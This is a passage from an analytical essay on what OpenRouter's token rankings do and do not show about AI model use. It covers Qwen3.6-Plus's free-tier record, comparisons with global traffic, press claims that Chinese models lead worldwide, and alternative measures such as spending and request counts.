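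At the average rate of 372,900 tokens per account, the record would have taken 3.75 million accounts. Aubakirova and colleagues report that OpenRouter had just over five million developers in late 2025, so it is much more likely that fewer accounts used the model far more heavily. One account running 25 of the 40-call jobs in a day, at 2.38 million tokens each, would use as many tokens as about 3,600 accounts at the median of 16,330.

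Token counts also don't measure completed work. They include failed jobs, and a model that fixes a bug in fewer steps gets a lower count. OpenRouter records whether a request ended with the model calling a tool, such as a file search. Borri and colleagues found that such requests' share of the platform's tokens grew from almost zero in 2024 to about half by April 2026. This growth shows that people were using models for more multi-step work, but a tool call is only one step and doesn't show whether the job succeeded.

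In the week of April 13, 2026, open-weight models processed 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for only 15.3% of spending. Customers therefore paid about five times as much for an average token from a closed model as for one from an open-weight model ((84.7 ÷ 51.6) ÷ (15.3 ÷ 48.4) = 5.2). Economists often measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Between January 2024 and April 2026, this index fell by 26% for tokens but rose by 72% for dollars, so token use became less concentrated among model developers while spending became more concentrated.

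A ranking by spending would have left out Qwen's record, because the free variant cost nothing. The record may also be missing from Borri and colleagues' data, since they describe every observation as a paid request. For the last week in their data, which began on April 13, they report 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 20.6 trillion in the public rankings. Free requests could explain most of the gap, although the data for that week may also be incomplete.

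A high token total can also come from people who try a model and leave. In the same data, the median account used a given model on one day, and three quarters used it on four days or fewer. About 5% of the accounts that tried a model used it in the twelfth week, and the rate was similar for open-weight models (4.8%) and closed ones (5.4%). The 40% retention that Aubakirova and colleagues found in the fifth month was for the best cohorts only.

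Qwen3.6-Plus's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell unusually fast, from 17% in the record week to about 0.8% in June, a drop of 95%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* followed 62 leading models and found that the typical one lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period. The comparison is rough, because the paper measures revenue, while Qwen's figure is for tokens and starts when the model was free. A model's share can also fall without its use falling. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. But Qwen's daily token count fell along with its share.

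Use inside companies is hard to measure from OpenRouter's data. An account may belong to one hobbyist or to a company with thousands of employees, and large companies often buy directly from model developers under negotiated contracts.

Heavy use inside a company doesn't prove the model is useful there either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* describes how Silicon Valley executives promoted high token use in spring 2026 as a sign of a good employee. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it. By summer, companies were looking for cheaper models because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared the fad to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

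### What the counts do well

OpenRouter counts what its customers send, so its figures don't depend on people's memory or on what a company chooses to announce. It applies the same rules to hundreds of competing models and publishes the results daily. Model developers usually publish figures only for their own products, and only when they want to.

The daily counts are especially good for spotting sudden changes. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about one trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release on September 10, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In April, the counts showed within two days that developers had taken up Qwen3.6-Plus, and within about two weeks that it had dropped out of the leading group, both of which a quarterly survey might well have missed.

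Researchers can also follow these changes over long periods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reconstructs weekly figures for 2024 to 2026, mostly from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's pages. Fradkin collected daily figures for 249 models over three months in 2025.

The token ranking changes so often that a high position is weak evidence that a model will stay there. In the last 90 days of Borri and colleagues' data, 58% of the top ten models by tokens were still in the top ten four weeks later, and 35% were after twelve weeks. For the top ten by requests, the figures were 87% and 80%.

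### How much of the world's traffic OpenRouter handles

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's tokens in spring 2026. They put its monthly traffic at about 100 trillion tokens in May and the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Google reported 3.2 quadrillion a month at its 2026 developer conference. OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The table converts the monthly figures to daily ones, assuming 30-day months, and adds a March figure from China's National Data Administration.

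| Traffic | Tokens per day | Qwen's record as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 16% |
| Google, all products, spring 2026 | 107 trillion | 1.3% |
| Models in China, March 2026 | 140 trillion | 1.0% |
| World, estimate for May 2026 | 167 to 233 trillion | 0.6% to 0.8% |

OpenAI's figure is the most relevant comparison because it also covers API traffic, but that traffic had probably grown by April. Google's figure includes products in which users never chose a model.

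The world estimate is probably too low. China's 140 trillion tokens a day come to 4.2 quadrillion a month, and adding Google's 3.2 quadrillion gives 7.4 quadrillion before counting OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else. OpenRouter's share was therefore at most about 1.4% (100 trillion ÷ 7.4 quadrillion), unless the Chinese and Google figures include traffic that the estimate leaves out. The platform has since grown, to 210 trillion tokens a week in November, but its share may not have increased. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that OpenRouter's token volume had grown no faster than Google's.

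OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that customers send directly to Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and use of those companies' own chat services. Fradkin notes that some popular programming tools, such as Cursor, apparently don't use OpenRouter either. The figures also leave out open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that this affects small models most, since they are the easiest to run at home, so total use of small models could be growing even while their share on OpenRouter falls.

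Only Alibaba could run Qwen3.6-Plus, so the traffic that OpenRouter didn't count must have gone through Alibaba's own services. OpenRouter's count is therefore a minimum for the model's use worldwide, and the total could be many times higher.

### Who uses the platform

OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. Fradkin found that programming tools and apps for chatting with fictional characters sent a disproportionate share of OpenRouter's traffic. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Customers missing from the data probably behave differently. A company that has tested a model thoroughly may be slow to replace it, while a chat service can move all its users to a new model overnight.

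A few applications can also change the rankings by themselves. In the week before April 11, 2025, the coding agents Cline and Roo Code sent 546 billion tokens, about 31% of OpenRouter's traffic at the time (546 ÷ (250 × 7)). A year later, OpenClaw alone sent about a quarter of the traffic. If such an application changed its default model, the ranking could change sharply even if few users chose the new model. Fradkin also warns that if a large app joins OpenRouter just as a new model comes out, the extra traffic can look like demand for the model.

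Users' locations are also uncertain. Aubakirova and colleagues assigned accounts to regions by the country linked to the payment method or registration. A multinational company may pay for all its offices from one country, and an app's users may live anywhere. An account that has only used free models may have no payment method, so location data would be especially unreliable for Qwen's record.

With this method, Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% over the year to November 2025. In their discussion, Aubakirova and colleagues describe the same figures as shares of tokens, but the two shares would differ if Asian customers chose cheaper models. About 83% of tokens were in English and only 5% in simplified Chinese, although open models from China averaged 13% of weekly tokens over the year. People working in languages other than Chinese therefore probably accounted for much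 of the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter.

Differences between tokenizers could reverse the order of two models with similar totals, but they can't explain why one model has several times as many tokens as its rivals.

### Do Chinese models lead "global" usage?

Several news outlets, including China Daily in *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), have used OpenRouter's rankings to claim that Chinese models lead worldwide. In October, Chu wrote that AI models "worldwide" had processed 172 trillion tokens in a week, but that was OpenRouter's total. Models in China were already processing about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, which comes to 172 trillion in about 30 hours.

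The national totals cover only part of OpenRouter's traffic. The platform's chart names the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others", and the press totals count only the named models. In the record week, the totals from GMT8 Press left out 41% of the platform's traffic (11.01 ÷ 27).

Later reports appear to use the same method. In Chu's figures for October, the five largest Chinese models account for 81.8 of the 86.7 trillion tokens credited to China, leaving less than 5 trillion for all the others. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) explicitly gives its totals for the top nine.

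The last column in the table shows whether the Chinese lead would hold if every unlisted token had gone to an American model. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Week in 2026 | Platform | Listed Chinese models | Listed American models | Unlisted | American total if all unlisted tokens were American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 to April 5 | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 11.01 | 14.04 |
| June 22 to 28 | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 | 22.06 | 26.31 |
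| September 7 to 13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| October 5 to 11 | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 66.29 | 85.26 |
| November 16 to 22 | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 79.63 | 98.84 |

By October, Chinese models were ahead on OpenRouter even under this extreme assumption. They were almost certainly ahead in the record week too, since American models would have had to account for at least 90% of the unlisted tokens to match them ((12.96 − 3.03) ÷ 11.01).

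But the Chinese lead in the record week depended heavily on free use. Without the two free Qwen listings, the listed Chinese models had 6.72 trillion tokens (12.96 − 6.24). American models would then have matched the Chinese total if they had about two thirds of the unlisted tokens and Chinese models had the rest, which is quite possible.

The published totals also exaggerate the Chinese models' lead. In June, the listed Chinese models had 4.8 times as many tokens as the American ones (20.39 trillion ÷ 4.25 trillion). 宋 also cites the research firm Exponential View, which reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had 33% of token requests on OpenRouter that month, down from 72% a year earlier. If that is a share of tokens, the three companies had about 15 trillion in the week of June 22 (0.33 × 46.7 trillion), more than three times the American total published in the press. Even if Chinese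 models had all the remaining tokens, they would have had only about twice as many as American ones (67 ÷ 33).

Counting only nine models also distorts the weekly changes. Yicai Global reported that use of American models rose by almost 30% in the week to November 22, when three of them were in the top nine. About a week earlier, OpenRouter's top nine included only two, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, with a combined 13.85 trillion tokens. Much of the reported rise probably came from adding a third model to the total.

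There is still a good case that the Chinese lead on OpenRouter is real and lasting. By late November, it had lasted 30 weeks, and much of it came from paid models. The only listing marked free in OpenRouter's top ten for that month was an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Subsidies don't seem to be the main explanation either. According to Yicai Global, a survey by the bank UBS found that most Chinese model developers had gross profit margins of 20% to 40%. UBS analyst Xiong Wei reported that some of the world's leading technology companies had begun to consider Chinese open-source models for their own work.

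The lead is much less impressive in money. About 90% of V4.1 Flash's traffic was cached text, priced at around 0.6 US cents per million tokens, or $6,000 per trillion. In 2025, customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or almost $2 million per trillion. The Claude figure is higher partly because it also includes new input and output, which cost more than cached text. But the gap is so large that a Chinese model can easily lead in tokens while earning far less than an American one. Yicai Global also concludes that Chinese developers have trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

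The Chinese developers' lead is also narrower in requests than in tokens. In the week of November 2, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Qwen and Tencent received 47.2% of text requests on OpenRouter. OpenAI, Anthropic and a third developer that is almost certainly Google received 38.7%. The remaining requests, about 14%, went to smaller or unidentified developers, and could reverse the order if most of them went to American ones.

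Neither OpenRouter's data nor the available totals show which country's models are used most worldwide. Models in China processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March. Google and OpenAI's API together come to about 115 trillion (107 + 8.6), but that total excludes ChatGPT, Anthropic and every other American developer, and the figures are from different months. The rankings show at most that developers on OpenRouter send more text to Chinese models than to American ones.

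### Switching and using several models

Fradkin found that new models sometimes draw users from older ones and sometimes create new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rival companies' models didn't change noticeably. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious drop in use of any similar model, so it seems to have expanded the market.

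Roughly 70% of Qwen's traffic in its record week was apparently new to OpenRouter, since the traffic that other models lost equals only about 30% of what the two free listings processed (1.9 ÷ 6.24). OpenRouter's total later fell, which suggests that much of this new demand was temporary.

Over longer periods, competition between companies matters more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* attributes about four fifths of a leading model's lost revenue share to newer models from rivals. Most of the loss comes from existing applications switching models, rather than from applications arriving or leaving. A leading model's share of tokens halves in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't decline in translation.

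Many customers use several models, but usually not equally. In the data from Borri and colleagues, 60% of accounts had used at least two models and 30% at least five, but the median account sent 93% of its tokens to a single model. Fradkin found that Cline, Roo Code and two popular chat apps all used a mix of models. But in April 2026, only 36% of applications used more than one. Cline and Roo Code have many users who can choose their own model, whereas a small application may need only one model for one job.

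User counts are also harder to interpret when developers use several models. A developer who tries Qwen for an afternoon and sends the rest of the month's work to Claude counts as one user for each model.

Economists disagree about how much price affects these choices. Using public data, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated that a 1% lower price goes with about 1.1% more use of an open-weight model. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with OpenRouter's internal data, and their estimates ranged from no clear effect to 1.2% more use, depending on what they compared. When they compared companies hosting the same model on the same day, cheaper hosts did not clearly get more traffic, which suggests that small price differences between hosts matter less than many people would expect. These estimates don't predict what happens when a model is free.

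### Measures that would complement tokens

Two months before Qwen's record, Sun (2026), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标* that AI companies increasingly used token consumption as evidence of market leadership even though it doesn't reliably reflect business value, efficiency or sustainability. The criticism fits Qwen's record well, because customers paid nothing for those tokens and most of them stopped using the model within weeks.

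Spending data would be the most useful addition to token counts. OpenRouter doesn't publish a ranking by spending, but *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates one by multiplying each model's prompt and completion tokens by its list prices, with a lower price for cached text where the data allow it. In the median week, the ten largest models accounted for 88% of estimated revenue. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period they studied in 2025.

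Estimates from list prices can mislead. Borri and colleagues found that the average price customers actually paid per token fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026, while an earlier study using list prices had found it roughly constant. OpenRouter could solve this by publishing actual spending for each model. But a spending ranking would still favor expensive models and count free ones as zero, however useful they were.

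Separate figures for new and cached tokens would also help. By April 2026, cached tokens made up roughly 40% to 50% of OpenRouter's total, but the share varies greatly between models. At a 90% cache share, counting only new tokens would reduce V4.1 Flash's 41 trillion tokens in one October week to about 4 trillion. A model with little cached traffic would lose far less and could move up the ranking.

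Counts of requests and active accounts would show how widely people use a model, since one long prompt can't raise them much. OpenRouter already publishes some request counts, and they can differ sharply from the token ranking. In the week of November 2, a model called Jev 1.13 received 636 million short requests, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek's most-used model received in the same size range, but Jev was not in the top ten by tokens that month. Request counts are also imperfect, because an agent that works in many small steps makes more requests than one that does the same job in a few large ones.

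The median use per active account would be as important as the number of active accounts, because a million accounts could each send one test message or use a model every day. OpenRouter could also report how many accounts are still using a model after twelve weeks and how many of them pay.

None of these figures would show whether the models did the work well. Judging that requires the cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts. OpenRouter usually can't tell a fixed bug from a failed attempt without the text of requests. The companies using the models can, because they know whether the code passed its tests and whether anyone had to redo the work.
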